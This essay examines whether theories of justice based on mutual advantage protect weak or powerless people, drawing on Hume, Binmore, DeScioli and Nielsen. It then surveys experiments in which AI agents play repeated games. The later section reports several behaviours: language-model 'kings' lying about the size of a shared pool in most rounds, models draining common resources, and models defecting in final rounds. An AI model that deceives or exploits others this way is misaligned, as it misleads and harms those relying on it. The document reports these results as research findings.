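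Defenders of mutual advantage could reasonably say that no theory of justice can guarantee that people will behave justly. But von Platz's complaint is about what justice requires. Someone who believes in equal concern can say that a society that neglects its disabled members is unjust, however stable it is. A defender of mutual advantage can't say this if the society's rules benefit everyone who takes part.

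To predict what will happen to the vulnerable, it matters most how likely protection is. Van Schoelandt sees this as a subject for research into the conditions that make inclusion more or less likely. The examples above suggest that inclusion is more likely when vulnerable people are few compared with contributors, when contributors care about the future, and when permanent need is hard to tell from temporary need.

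Van Schoelandt mentions a further worry in a note but sets it aside. Even if the vulnerable receive help, the rules might treat that help as something contributors owe each other, not something they owe the vulnerable. In the sickness example, the other contributors hold a worker responsible for ignoring a vulnerable colleague, but they could agree to forgive the worker without asking the colleague. If the colleague had their own claim to help, they would have a say in whether the worker was forgiven.

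Vanderschraaf thinks the real danger is that the theory is "too inclusive". Once contribution is no longer required, a society based on mutual advantage might have to extend the benefits of justice to human embryos and some animals. But the game doesn't show that a society would have to include any of them, since it has exclusive equilibria as well as inclusive ones.

### Does it have to be justice?

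Sugden thinks Vanderschraaf is trying to prove something that Hume never needed to prove. For Hume, "justice" was only the usual name for rules about property, its transfer by consent, and promises. What he called duties of humanity could be equally strict, and the law could enforce them too. Hume wrote that a rich man has a moral obligation to give people in need part of his surplus, and in his day the law required every British parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local taxes.

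Sugden also denies that the relationship between contributors and vulnerable members is mutually advantageous. Two farmers might agree to help each other with the harvest, but a selfish farmer wouldn't make that agreement with someone who could never help. He thinks contributors might include vulnerable members anyway, either because a wider rule is only a small mental step away or because excluding them would be inhumane. Once they had done so, self-interest would keep each contributor following the rule, and contributors would come to see it as an obligation, which Sugden suggests is all anyone could want.

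Eriksson answers that the label matters, because people take an accusation of injustice much more seriously than one of stinginess, and someone who has to appeal to other people's goodwill is in a weaker position than someone who can claim a share by right. That is true of how people argue, but a disabled person might still do better under a strictly enforced duty of humanity than under a duty of justice that everyone ignored. The more serious difficulty with Sugden's account is that contributors might not adopt the inclusive rule at all. They might lack humane feelings, and they might not make the small mental step to it if they noticed how much they would lose.

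### When the strong need other people

Weak people are safer if someone else will punish those who mistreat them. Suppose a landowner can gain 2 points once by cheating a tenant who can't retaliate, and has a discount factor of 0.8, so that losing a point in every later round is as bad as losing 4 points now. The landowner also trades with ten neighbours, and each relationship is worth 0.2 points a round more than the next best option. If two neighbours stop trading with the landowner because of how the tenant was treated, the loss is equivalent to 1.6 points now, so the landowner still gains overall from cheating. If a third neighbour also stops, the loss rises to 2.4 points, which is more than the landowner gained by cheating.

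The neighbours need a reason to boycott the landowner, because a neighbour who stops trading probably gives up a profit, whereas workers who refuse to help a guilty colleague save money. One reason might be that the boycott spreads to anyone who keeps trading with the landowner, as in Koons's example. Or the neighbours might be angry on the tenant's behalf. Sugden argues that people feel resentment when someone deliberately harms them by breaking a rule they expected that person to follow, and that bystanders who follow the rule themselves sympathize. So bystanders might make us feel the resentment of Hume's creatures even if the creatures couldn't do so themselves.

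Objections from third parties protect the weak only if the strong need the people who object. A landowner who could sell everything abroad could ignore neighbours who objected to the treatment of tenants, and landowners who needed only each other could agree not to object.

### When the weak can outnumber the strong

Hobbes pointed out that weak people can join forces, and they can do this without outside help. Four people with a strength of 3 each can together beat a bully with a strength of 10.

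In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm collected reports of foragers doing something like this. They kept would-be bullies in check by mocking them, ignoring their orders, driving them out or, in extreme cases, killing them. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group's ordinary members jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

Sergey Gavrilets, in *On the evolutionary origins of the egalitarian syndrome* (2012), modelled how a willingness to help a bully's victim could evolve. In his model, stronger individuals take resources from weaker ones and have more offspring as a result. Because group members compete to reproduce, a bully's gain harms bystanders as well as the victim, especially in small groups. Under fairly general conditions, bystanders benefit when someone stops the bully, and a tendency to side with victims can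 then spread and greatly reduce inequality. This requires coalitions to be very effective against bullies, because joining a fight brings only danger if the bully can beat four people as easily as one.

Coalitions therefore restrain the strong only when others can outnumber them and the strong don't form a better coalition of their own. Coalitions also help the moderately weak more than the powerless. Adding someone with a strength of 0 to the four allies doesn't help them win, so the allies have no strategic reason to share with that person afterwards. The bystanders in Gavrilets's model would defend even a powerless victim from a bully, but this only protects food the victim already has and doesn't feed someone who has none.

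### When the strong may become weak

Insurance gives the strong a reason to provide food as well as protection, because they may need it themselves one day. How much they would want to provide depends on how likely that is. Take the person who is always either a provider or inactive, and who meets only inactive recipients when providing. Suppose this person could choose what share all providers must give, including the share they would receive themselves when inactive. If they are inactive a fraction $\lambda$ of the time, the share $s$ that maximizes their average satisfaction is given by

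$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \left(\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\right)^2.$$

| How often the person is inactive | Share they would want providers to give |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 20% | 6% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.01% |
| Never | 0% |

The exact numbers depend on the square-root assumption, and a more cautious person would want a larger share. But a self-interested person who is certain never to need help would choose a share of zero, however cautious they were.

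Insurance works best against weaknesses that nobody can avoid. Van Schoelandt observes that hardly any society thinks people lose their claims to justice when they fall asleep, and mutual advantage easily explains why, since everyone sleeps. Illness and old age are nearly as universal. Eriksson thinks mutual advantage might also protect people who become disabled later in life, if selfish people would agree to some form of social insurance. But an adult born without a severe disability doesn't need insurance against being born with one. Insurance therefore gives that adult a reason to support people disabled by accidents but not people disabled from birth, unless the scheme can't tell the two groups apart.

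## Can strategic interaction explain impartiality?

If people had to choose society's rules before learning who they would be, they would want insurance even against being born with a severe disability. Rawls called this standpoint the original position and used it to work out what makes institutions just. Binmore thinks people already use something like it every day because evolution gave them the habit. If he is right, strategic interaction might explain impartiality as well as fairness between equals.

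### Trading places in the imagination

In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) starts with small problems, such as who goes through a door first, how long each person gets to speak and whose turn it is to wash the dishes. Each has many possible equilibria. A leader could pick one, but Binmore says that our foraging ancestors had no leaders and needed some other way to choose. On his theory, people settle on whatever they would have agreed to if they hadn't known which of them they were going to be. They reach this result without thinking, much as they tie their shoelaces, rather than by actually negotiating.

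To do this, people must be able to compare being one person in one situation with being someone else in another. Binmore calls these comparisons empathetic preferences. Suppose Eve is modest, while Adam likes apples and doesn't mind being naked. Someone might prefer being Eve with a fig leaf to being Adam with an apple. This judgement takes account of Eve's and Adam's tastes and doesn't require affection for either of them. The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, such preferences amount to an exchange rate between Adam's units of satisfaction and Eve's. Binmore expresses this rate by giving each person a number called a social index.

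Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* reproduces an example of Binmore's that shows what the indices do. Adam and Eve want to meet in one of ten places, which suit them differently. If they don't meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. The table shows how much more each would get by meeting in four of the places.

| Place | Adam's gain | Eve's gain | Total gain | Adam's index : Eve's index |
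|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 1 : 2 |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | 48 | 1 : 1 |
| 7 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 3 : 2 |
| 8 | 36 | 16 | 52 | 9 : 4 |

Place 7 is the Nash bargaining solution, which Adam and Eve would reach by ordinary bargaining. Now suppose they have equal indices and must choose without knowing who will be Adam. If someone could force them to keep the agreement, they would choose place 8, where the average gain is 26. But if nobody can, whoever turns out to be Eve gains only 16 and will ask to draw again. Only place 6 gives neither a reason to do that. Binmore therefore expects people to choose equal gains when no outsider can enforce a deal. If their indices differ, he expects gains in proportion to the indices, as in the last column.

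### From hungry bats to fair shares

Binmore thinks this habit grew out of mutual insurance. A vampire bat that goes about sixty hours without feeding is likely to die. Hungry bats beg blood from their roostmates, who are much more likely to give some to a bat that has helped them before. Early humans who foraged separately would have gained from a similar arrangement. Before setting out, neither Adam nor Eve knows who will come home with food, so each has to consider how they would feel as the one with food and as the one without it.

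In an insurance deal, Adam might really be the unlucky one, but in the original position he has to imagine becoming Eve, which can't happen. Binmore suggests that family relationships made the step from one to the other possible. Evolution favours caring about relatives in proportion to how closely related they are, so that a full cousin's reproductive success counts for one-eighth as much as one's own. This gave people a way to weigh others' interests against their own. They then treated some strangers as relatives by mistake. Most of these mistakes would have died out, but a few lasted because they happened to produce an equilibrium among strangers too.

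The last step matters for the weak because it means an imagined exchange of places survives only where it leads to an equilibrium. Binmore describes fairness as "a means of balancing power rather than as a substitute for power". With equal indices, the strong and weak sides in the earlier bargaining example would still get 7.5 and 2.5 units. Binmore predicts that people will think it fair for someone of high status to get a smaller share of the gains from agreeing. But even if the weak side gained twice as much as the strong side, the weak side would end up with 3 units and the strong side with 7.

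The indices can also build in inequality. Binmore thinks people learn them by imitating those they admire, and that the indices inevitably reflect a society's power structure. If people in the society of dark and light agents learned indices of 7 and 3, imagining themselves on the other side would only confirm the 70–30 split. If Hume's powerless creatures can't retaliate and nobody will defend them, the only equilibrium may be the one where the strong take everything, so the device couldn't be used to select another.

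It is also unclear whether people use the device. In a comment printed with Binmore's lecture, Sugden considers two drivers who meet at a crossroads. In his experience, whoever arrives first goes first. He argues that drivers follow this rule because they expect others to, and that they resent people who break it. They don't need to imagine a bargain. Binmore replies that evolution can lead to the same equilibria as rational bargaining, so the theory doesn't require drivers to calculate. That answers the worry about calculation, but it doesn't show that the original position explains the drivers' rule better than convention does.

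Binmore's main evidence is that foragers as far apart as Greenland and the Kalahari share food, especially meat, very equally. But coalitions against bullies could produce equal sharing too. A better test would be whether fairness norms everywhere respond in the same way to need, ability, effort and status, as he predicts.

### Could people use it on a larger scale?

Binmore hopes that people will use the original position to guide large social reforms as well as to decide who washes the dishes. Ślepowroński argues in *Œconomia* that Binmore's own theory undermines this hope. Binmore warns against generalizing from small, close-knit groups to whole societies, and he attributes cooperation in one-shot laboratory games to confusion about fairness outside the setting where it evolved. If so, Ślepowroński questions whether we should rely on the same instinct to redesign a modern economy.

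Ślepowroński adds that Binmore doesn't compare fairness with other ways of coordinating, such as prices, laws and chains of command. During a disaster, for example, people usually rely on someone giving orders. Following the philosopher Cyril Hédoin, Ślepowroński also points out that people who learn that past power relations shaped their sense of fairness may stop trusting it.

This is a gap in Binmore's case for reform, but it doesn't prove that fairness would fail on a large scale. A habit can work outside the setting where it evolved, and Binmore's story depends on this having happened when people began treating strangers as relatives. Ślepowroński proposes relying on fairness in local groups and on markets and governments for larger tasks. He recognizes that local fairness could entrench something like a caste system, so he wants higher-level rules that guarantee basic rights and the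 freedom to leave. Weaker parties would need those guarantees most, and on his account the local sense of fairness can't provide them.

### Which side should a bystander take?

Binmore compares the blindfold on statues of Justice to not knowing who one will be. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009), in *Mysteries of morality*, use the same statue to describe three things they think evolutionary theories have failed to explain. People judge quarrels that don't involve them (the scales), want wrongdoers punished (the sword) and at least claim not to favour anyone (the blindfold). Quarrels often draw in bystanders. In American crime statistics from the 1990s, third parties were present at 72% of assaults, and about half of them got involved.

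DeScioli and Kurzban proposed an explanation in *A solution to the mysteries of morality* (2013). Suppose Ann steals from Ben in front of ten bystanders, four of them her friends and six of them his. If everyone backs their own friend, the theft becomes a fight between two groups. The bystanders could avoid this by all supporting whoever has higher status, but then high-status people would learn that they can exploit everyone else.

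If the bystanders all oppose the thief instead, they avoid fighting each other without giving anyone permanent power. Once this is the custom, a friend who backs Ann has to face the nine other bystanders. If Ben steals from Ann next month, the same people will oppose him.

| How bystanders choose | Do they end up on the same side? | Who benefits over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Support the person of higher status | Yes | People of high status |
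| Support their own friend | Often not | People with strong allies |
| Oppose whoever did the worse thing | Yes, if they agree on the rules | Whoever the rules favour |

If moral judgement helps bystanders choose sides, that would explain why people sometimes condemn their own friends and relatives. DeScioli (2016), in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, argues that it also explains why people judge actions and not just consequences. For example, most people think it is wrong to push one person off a footbridge to save five others. But people report being more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers than one stranger to save five strangers. This is decent evidence that the rule against killing isn't just a rough guide to helping others, and that moral judgement does something other than promote kindness. It is much weaker evidence that the function of moral judgement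 is to help bystanders choose sides, since a rule against killing could have other origins.

The theory explains why bystanders would apply a rule impartially, whoever broke it, but the rule itself need not give everyone's interests the same weight. If a hungry person takes food from someone who has plenty and refuses to share, a rule against stealing makes the hungry person the wrongdoer, while a rule against refusing to share makes the owner the wrongdoer. Either rule would put all the bystanders on the same side. So would a rule that light agents must never ask for half, which bystanders could enforce against every light agent without favouritism.

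People therefore have a reason to argue over the rules, and DeScioli cites experiments in which they promote the rules that benefit them most. According to *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma are perceived to be more prosocial in economic games than they actually are*, the theory implies that the most common rules will be those people would choose without knowing their own identity, such as a ban on killing, because most people favour them. Such rules give some protection to weak people who share a danger with the majority, but less to a small group whose problems nobody else has.

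Bystanders can still make a great difference to the weak. DeScioli imagines someone alone on a desert island with a huge man who demands their food. Telling the man that he is doing wrong won't help much, but if fifty other people live there, the accusation might bring dozens of defenders. The bystanders would have to regard the threat as wrong, though, and if they were too weak to resist him, the safest way for them all to take the same side would be to support him.

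In *Morality*, a Center for Humans and Nature essay for general readers, DeScioli adds that bystanders weigh their relationships against the trouble of opposing everyone else, so they aren't always impartial even about the act. He concludes that moral rules do good only incidentally and that people who want to be better should rely on their altruism instead.

### "Unless I am Galactic Overlord"

When bystanders judge actions, people need to defend what they do in terms that others will accept. Pinker bases an argument for impartiality on a similar need. Suppose Ben is standing on Ann's foot and she wants him to move. She won't persuade him by saying that her interests are special, because he could say the same about his. She needs a reason that would also apply if she were standing on his foot.

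Pinker's argument makes an exception with the words "Unless I am Galactic Overlord". An overlord doesn't have to persuade Ben, because Ben will move when ordered. So the argument as stated gives Ann a reason to be impartial only because she needs Ben's agreement.

A later version makes this dependence explicit. It appears in Persuasion's *Why It Is Rational To Be Good*, an excerpt from Pinker's 2021 book on rationality, and assumes that people want good things to happen to them and that their well-being depends on what others do. Pinker defends both assumptions by pointing out that real reasoners have fragile bodies and evolved in communities. That is a good reason to think that few people are independent of everyone else. But people can depend heavily on some others and hardly at all on the rest. Two landowners might agree not to burn each other's barns without either claiming to be special,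 but their agreement would not protect their tenants.

People can also win agreement without giving an impartial reason. The strong side in the bargaining example can get the weak side to accept 2.5 units just by pointing out that the alternative is one. Pinker adds that impartiality makes everyone better off on average, because people can often help each other while giving up little. But this gives someone who will never need help no selfish reason to be impartial.

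The best reply on Pinker's behalf comes from the philosopher Peter Singer. As Pinker summarizes Singer's *The Expanding Circle*, evolution made us overvalue ourselves, our relatives and our clan, but reasoning leads us to extend our concern to more and more sentient beings. People may start giving reasons because they need each other's agreement, and then find that the reasons apply more widely than they intended.

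Suppose one landowner persuades another not to burn barns by arguing that a family could go hungry over the winter. A tenant's family could go hungry too. The landowner might not care, but a daughter who grew up hearing the argument might ask why it doesn't apply to tenants. If she later became powerful enough not to need anyone's agreement, she might still believe that hunger was a reason not to burn people's barns.

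Whether this reply works depends on whether people come to believe the reasons they give. Someone who used the argument about hunger only to protect a barn can drop it once the barn is safe. Believing the argument would make it harder to drop, just as Ben couldn't switch off his guilt when he had Ann's coins.

The historical evidence for the reply is mixed. Pinker quotes the philosopher Spinoza as saying that reasonable people want nothing for themselves that they don't also want for everyone else. Yet Binmore points out that Spinoza argued that women were naturally inferior, and that Aristotle thought barbarians were natural slaves. Both were exceptionally good at reasoning, but it didn't lead them as far towards impartiality as Singer would hope. Later generations rejected both views, which fits Singer's account, but women and enslaved people also fought for their own rights, so reasoning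 wasn't the only cause.

### A motive for justice, or its content?

Barry treats impartiality as a separate idea of justice with its own motive, rather than deriving it from self-interest. Nielsen (1994), in *Justice as a Kind of Impartiality*, contrasts this with justice as mutual advantage, whose terms have to reflect bargaining power because the strong would otherwise have an incentive to overturn them. Barry, like Rawls, wants to remove that influence, and defines just terms as those that rational people would agree on if they couldn't turn bargaining power into advantage.

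People who accept this idea of justice want to be able to defend their actions on grounds that others couldn't reasonably reject. Gauthier would say that this desire, unlike self-interest, is not obviously rational. Barry answers that Gauthier merely asserts this, and that caring about what one can defend impartially is as rational as self-interest. He admits that he can't prove it, but points out that almost everyone cares about justifying their actions without appealing to power. This is a reasonable defence of people who already have the desire, but it isn't meant to give a selfish person a reason to acquire it.

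DeScioli and Kurzban's theory might explain why the desire is so common, since people who expect bystanders to judge them need a defence that doesn't appeal to power, but the desire could still be sincere.

Nielsen argues that impartiality and mutual advantage answer different questions, so they aren't rivals. Impartiality is an account of what justice is: everyone's legitimate interests count equally. Mutual advantage is a motive for behaving justly that works even for someone who doesn't care about impartiality. Suppose a family facing starvation sends its children to work in harsh conditions. The family and the employer may both be better off with this deal than without it, but Nielsen thinks it is still plainly unjust, so mutual advantage can't be what makes something just. It can still give a selfish employer a reason to treat workers well if they are able to leave. In Vanderschraaf's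 game, it can sometimes also give selfish people a reason to help those who contribute nothing.

A follower of Hobbes might object that Nielsen's argument succeeds by definition. When the economist James Buchanan asks why anyone should care about moral equality, Nielsen replies that this amounts to asking why anyone should care about morality. That seems right, but it leaves Buchanan's question unanswered for anyone who doesn't already care about morality.

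Barry's version also has trouble protecting the weakest. The philosopher Will Kymlicka points out that infants, some people with severe mental disabilities and animals can't agree to anything or reject it. If justice depends on what people could agree on, it may leave out those who can't agree, much as bargaining does. Kymlicka thinks we should instead give their interests weight directly, because their lives can go well or badly.

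Nielsen accepts this as an account of what justice is, but thinks we still need some agreement to justify it. He proposes that we start from convictions we are confident about, such as the wrongness of slavery, and adjust them until they fit with one another and with what we know about people and societies. A rough consensus reached this way would be evidence about what justice requires, just as agreement among researchers can be evidence of what is true. An infant doesn't have to take part in the discussion for its interests to count.

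But somebody still has to act on the result. Nielsen accepts that a ruling group with secure enough power could exploit everyone else without any mistake in reasoning. Showing its members that this was unjust would give them a reason to stop only if they already cared about justice.

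## How fairly do AI agents behave in these games?

A researcher can easily put an AI agent in charge of three others and see what it takes from them, whereas it is hard to experiment on a human ruling group that nobody can resist. The results depend partly on how the agent was trained. Some agents start out knowing nothing about the game and learn only from a numerical reward, such as points, so they have to discover reciprocity for themselves. Others are language models, which already encounter reciprocity in the huge amounts of human writing they learn to predict during pretraining. They are then trained further to be useful assistants.

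### Learning from reward alone

A reinforcement learning agent tries different actions, estimates the reward from each, and comes to prefer those with the highest estimates. If it plays the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and treats its partner's behaviour as fixed, it will learn to defect. Two agents that both learn this way end up with 1 point each.

Reciprocity becomes worthwhile to an agent once it considers how its partner learns. Suppose Ben gradually does more of whatever has earned him more over several rounds. If Ann always cooperates, he learns that defecting gets him 5 points a round instead of 3. If she copies his last move, repeated defection gets him 5 points once and then 1 point a round, so he learns that cooperating is better. Ann gives up 2 points in the short run when she returns his cooperation, and she will think this worthwhile only if she considers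 its effect on what he learns.

The same foresight would let Ann use one of Press and Dyson's extortionate strategies on a partner who only adapts. So this kind of foresight should produce reciprocity mainly between agents that both have it.

Simpler learners can still come to cooperate if their rewards include something besides their own points. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, simulated populations of 16 learners. In each of 30,000 episodes, every learner saw what the others had done in their last game, chose a partner and played one prisoner's dilemma. There were nine types of learner, including these five:

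| Type | What its reward depends on |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points |
| Utilitarian | The two players' combined points |
| Deontological | A penalty for defecting against someone who cooperated last time |
| Equality | How close the two players' points are |
| Kindness | A bonus for cooperating with anyone |

The other four types were antisocial opposites of the last four. Each population had eight learners of one type and one of each other type. Cooperation reached about 70% when the majority was utilitarian or kind, but only 60% when it was deontological. The deontological learners cooperated almost all the time, but they often chose aggressive partners, who exploited them. They probably chose these partners because a deontological learner can't incur the penalty with a partner who has just defected.

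Selfish learners mostly defected, even among kind learners. They cooperated most often, nearly 40% of the time, when the majority wanted equality. Equality learners also cooperated only about 40% of the time, since two defectors are as equal as two cooperators. Tennant and colleagues think the selfish learners came to match them. This is plausible because a partner who wants equal points has a reason to answer defection with defection, whereas a kind partner keeps cooperating. They also cite an earlier study in which a population of purely selfish learners came to cooperate when they could choose their partners, so the selfish learners' behaviour here may depend on who their partners were.

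### Language models in repeated games

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) was one of the first careful studies of how language models treat a partner over time. The researchers had five models play 1,224 games of ten rounds each, then looked more closely at OpenAI's GPT-4 in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0.

GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated, and scored 80 points. With a partner that defected in the first round and then always cooperated, it defected in the remaining nine rounds and scored 90. In effect it played grim trigger, which scored more points here because the partner never retaliated. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 in advance that the other player would defect only once, it defected in every round. When they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it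 started to forgive.

GPT-4 was also bad at taking turns. In a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places, it kept choosing its own favourite even though its partner was alternating between the two. It coordinated better when it first had to predict what the partner would do.

Newer models differ widely in how much they cooperate. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models were told there would be ten rounds, and they played against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit for tat. The table shows three contrasting results.

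| Model | Developer | Cooperation overall | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 71.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | OpenAI | 1.5% | under 3% |

For comparison, people cooperate about 37% of the time in one-shot games and between 10% and 20% of the time in the final round of repeated games.

A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Affonso found no general trend towards or away from cooperation in newer models. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, although the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time. Among Google's models, cooperation rose from 8% in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% in Gemini 3 Flash. Given these swings, the more capable models released since then may not behave like their predecessors.

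Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and then never in round ten, as the trader who is honest only with regular suppliers would. In its written reasoning, it referred to trust and reputation until the last round, when it used words such as "strategic" and "defect" instead.

Claude Opus 4.6 is harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that it may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that it may just not be inclined to work backwards from the last round. Its cooperation fell from nearly 100% in round one to 57% in round ten. This looks like a partial loss of commitment, but the whole decline could be retaliation, without any change in how it responded to partners near the end. It cooperated 93% of the time after a partner cooperated and only 4.5% of the time after a partner defected. If those rates held in every round, it would cooperate 57% of the time in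 round ten whenever about 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine.

### Fair or just accommodating?

A model that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't necessarily divide things equally. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% in the ultimatum game, much as people do, but asked for only 32% to 41% in the Nash demand game, which makes them modest rather than fair in Skyrms's terms. Two players who each ask for 41% leave 18% of the good unclaimed.

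Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. They designed their own trading game, so it is unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Three players started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player had private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players took turns proposing trades, nine in all. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and trades it for a green chip from a player who values blue at 90 cents, the first gains 30 cents and the second gains 40.

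The researchers recruited 216 people, then replayed the same starting positions with two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also wrote a Bayesian agent, which updates its estimates of the other players' values after each response and proposes the trade it expects to gain most from. The table compares results from the three-colour version.

| Players | Share of possible gains achieved | Typical proposal |
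|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | About as many chips offered as requested |
| GPT-4o | 62% | Often more chips offered than requested |
| Bayesian agents | between 74% and 80% across all versions | Fewer chips offered than requested, and often refused |

People and GPT-4o did about equally well overall but traded differently. People mostly traded chips one for one, a natural idea of fairness when nobody knows what the chips are worth to others. The language models made offers that others readily accepted, sometimes giving up five chips for one, and some of their proposals would have left them worse off. Tougher opponents might take advantage of this generosity, but the experiment could not show whether people or Bayesian agents would, because every group contained only one kind of player.

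*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) had five leading models haggle with each other over consumer goods. Models that opened aggressively and then conceded gradually did better than more accommodating ones. Competition between developers to sell effective negotiators could therefore make future models less generous.

### Where fair offers come from

Models might make fair offers because their training data contains so much text about people who do. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) found that suitably calibrated models reproduced overall patterns of human cooperation without being asked to play particular characters. In *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support*, Singh (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bhattacharya and colleagues as showing that fairness in bargaining emerges from pretraining.

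Some of this may be little more than recall of training data. People refuse unfair offers more often when they are sad or disgusted, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most models do the same after prompts that induce those emotions. The paper notes that the ultimatum game is so widely studied that the training data probably describe this effect. A model could therefore reproduce it without anything like a person's resentment of a low offer.

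Pretraining can't fully explain how cooperative a model is, because developers presumably draw on much of the same public writing, yet Affonso's rates range from 1.5% to 71.5%. It seems more likely that a model learns many ways to play during pretraining and that later training affects which one it uses. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, point out that developers train assistants on human ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. A model trained this way might concede too early because it is agreeable, whether or not the result is fair.

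Instructions also affect how models play, though models don't always follow them. Albayaydh and Zhao report that several studies found models refuse low offers unless told to maximize their earnings. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) includes a small check on four newer models, in which proposers told to be selfless did not reliably keep 30% or less for themselves. Three of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.2, accepted at least 80% of offers in nearly every condition, while acceptance by the smaller GPT-5.4 nano fell as low as 30%.

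The evidence on whether training for reward makes models less fair is mixed. Singh reports that such training destroyed even splits in a 2017 study by Lewis and colleagues, but that Chawla and colleagues later recovered nearly equal outcomes by changing how training was organized. In the haggling study's pilot experiments, reward training made two small models close deals too readily. The effect seems to depend on what is rewarded. For example, a model that receives no reward when talks fail may learn to accept poor terms.

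Reasoning before acting doesn't have a consistent effect either. Borah, reviewing 2025 work by Piedrahita and colleagues, reports that reasoning models contributed less to a common pot and less often punished others at their own expense. But in Affonso's data, Gemini 2.5 Flash and its reasoning version cooperated at nearly the same rate (28.5% and 26.5%).

### Under a boss and under a king

These games mostly put models among equals. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one agent power over the others, following a 2011 experiment with people by James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker. Four copies of the same model share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. After each round, whatever is left doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 is left, the pool collapses for good. An agent's payoff in a round is

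$$\frac{\text{dollars it takes}}{3} + \frac{\text{dollars left in the pool}}{4}.$$

An agent that takes an extra dollar gains about 8 cents and costs each of the others 25 cents. If all four take $15, half the pool is left, the pool refills completely, and each agent earns $20 a round.

In the first version, four equals choose at once and can take at most $30 each. In the second, a boss has the same limit but moves last, after seeing what three workers took. In the third, a king also moves last, after three peasants, and can take everything that is left. In the fourth, the king first announces the size of the pool and may lie about it. Borah ran each version five times with each of eleven models. The table shows how many runs lasted all twelve rounds.

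| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
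| **All runs (of 55)** | **52** | **36** | **15** | **7** |

The role names don't seem to explain this. Borah repeated the king version with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, calling the agents "Agent D" and "Agent A" instead of king and peasant. GPT-4o still survived every run, and GPT-4o-mini still collapsed in every run.

The pool can also survive without fair treatment. GPT-5 bosses took about $30 every round, the most they could, while their workers took only about $9 each, which kept the pool full. If the three workers in each group earned the same amount, Borah's published totals and inequality scores imply roughly these earnings for GPT-5.

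| | Leader | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Equals | $231 | $231 |
| Boss and workers | $294 | $216 |
| King and peasants | $55 | $43 |

Workers who held back so the boss could take more were in much the same position as Ben, who accepted exploitation because the alternative was worse.

Unlimited power, however, was bad for the ruler. The GPT-5 king earned less than a fifth of what the boss did. Suppose the peasants take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes another $15 earns $20 this round and can do the same in the next, whereas a king who takes all $75 earns $25 this round and nothing after that. Even a completely selfish king should therefore hold back until the last round. The collapses reflect short-sightedness as well as unfairness, so we can't use them to measure how selfish a model is.

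Ignorance doesn't explain the short-sightedness well. When Borah tested six of the models separately, they chose a sustainable plan over immediate gain in at least 92% of questions. GPT-4o-mini always correctly identified how much it could take without draining the pool, but as king it took 96% of what was left and ended the game in the first round. Distrust also played a part. GPT-5 peasants started taking more than an equal share in about the second round, and they often reasoned that restraint was pointless under a king with no limits.

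Even the most restrained kings weren't necessarily fair-minded. GPT-4o kings took about $15 a round through round eleven and then about $75 in round twelve, explaining that the pool no longer needed preserving. The peasants reasoned the same way. Gemini-3.1-Flash kings took more than an equal share in only one round of twelve, even though their peasants did so in every round. But when these kings could lie about the size of the pool, every run collapsed in three rounds.

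Kings lied about the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds across the six models that Borah analyzed in detail. The instructions told them that the announced figure need not be true, which may have encouraged them to lie.

Borah also compares the models with 19 human kings and concludes that GPT-4o was closest to them. This comparison seems unreliable because the human kings supposedly took an average of $18.16 from pools in which the peasants had left an average of only $13.41.

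### When equal treatment becomes expensive

Inequality in things other than power can also end cooperation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), agents based on Google's Gemini Pro acted as competing firms, each deciding how much to produce. The more they produced in total, the less each unit earned. If an agent values a unit at $b$, produces $x$, and total production is $X$, its profit is $bx - xX$.

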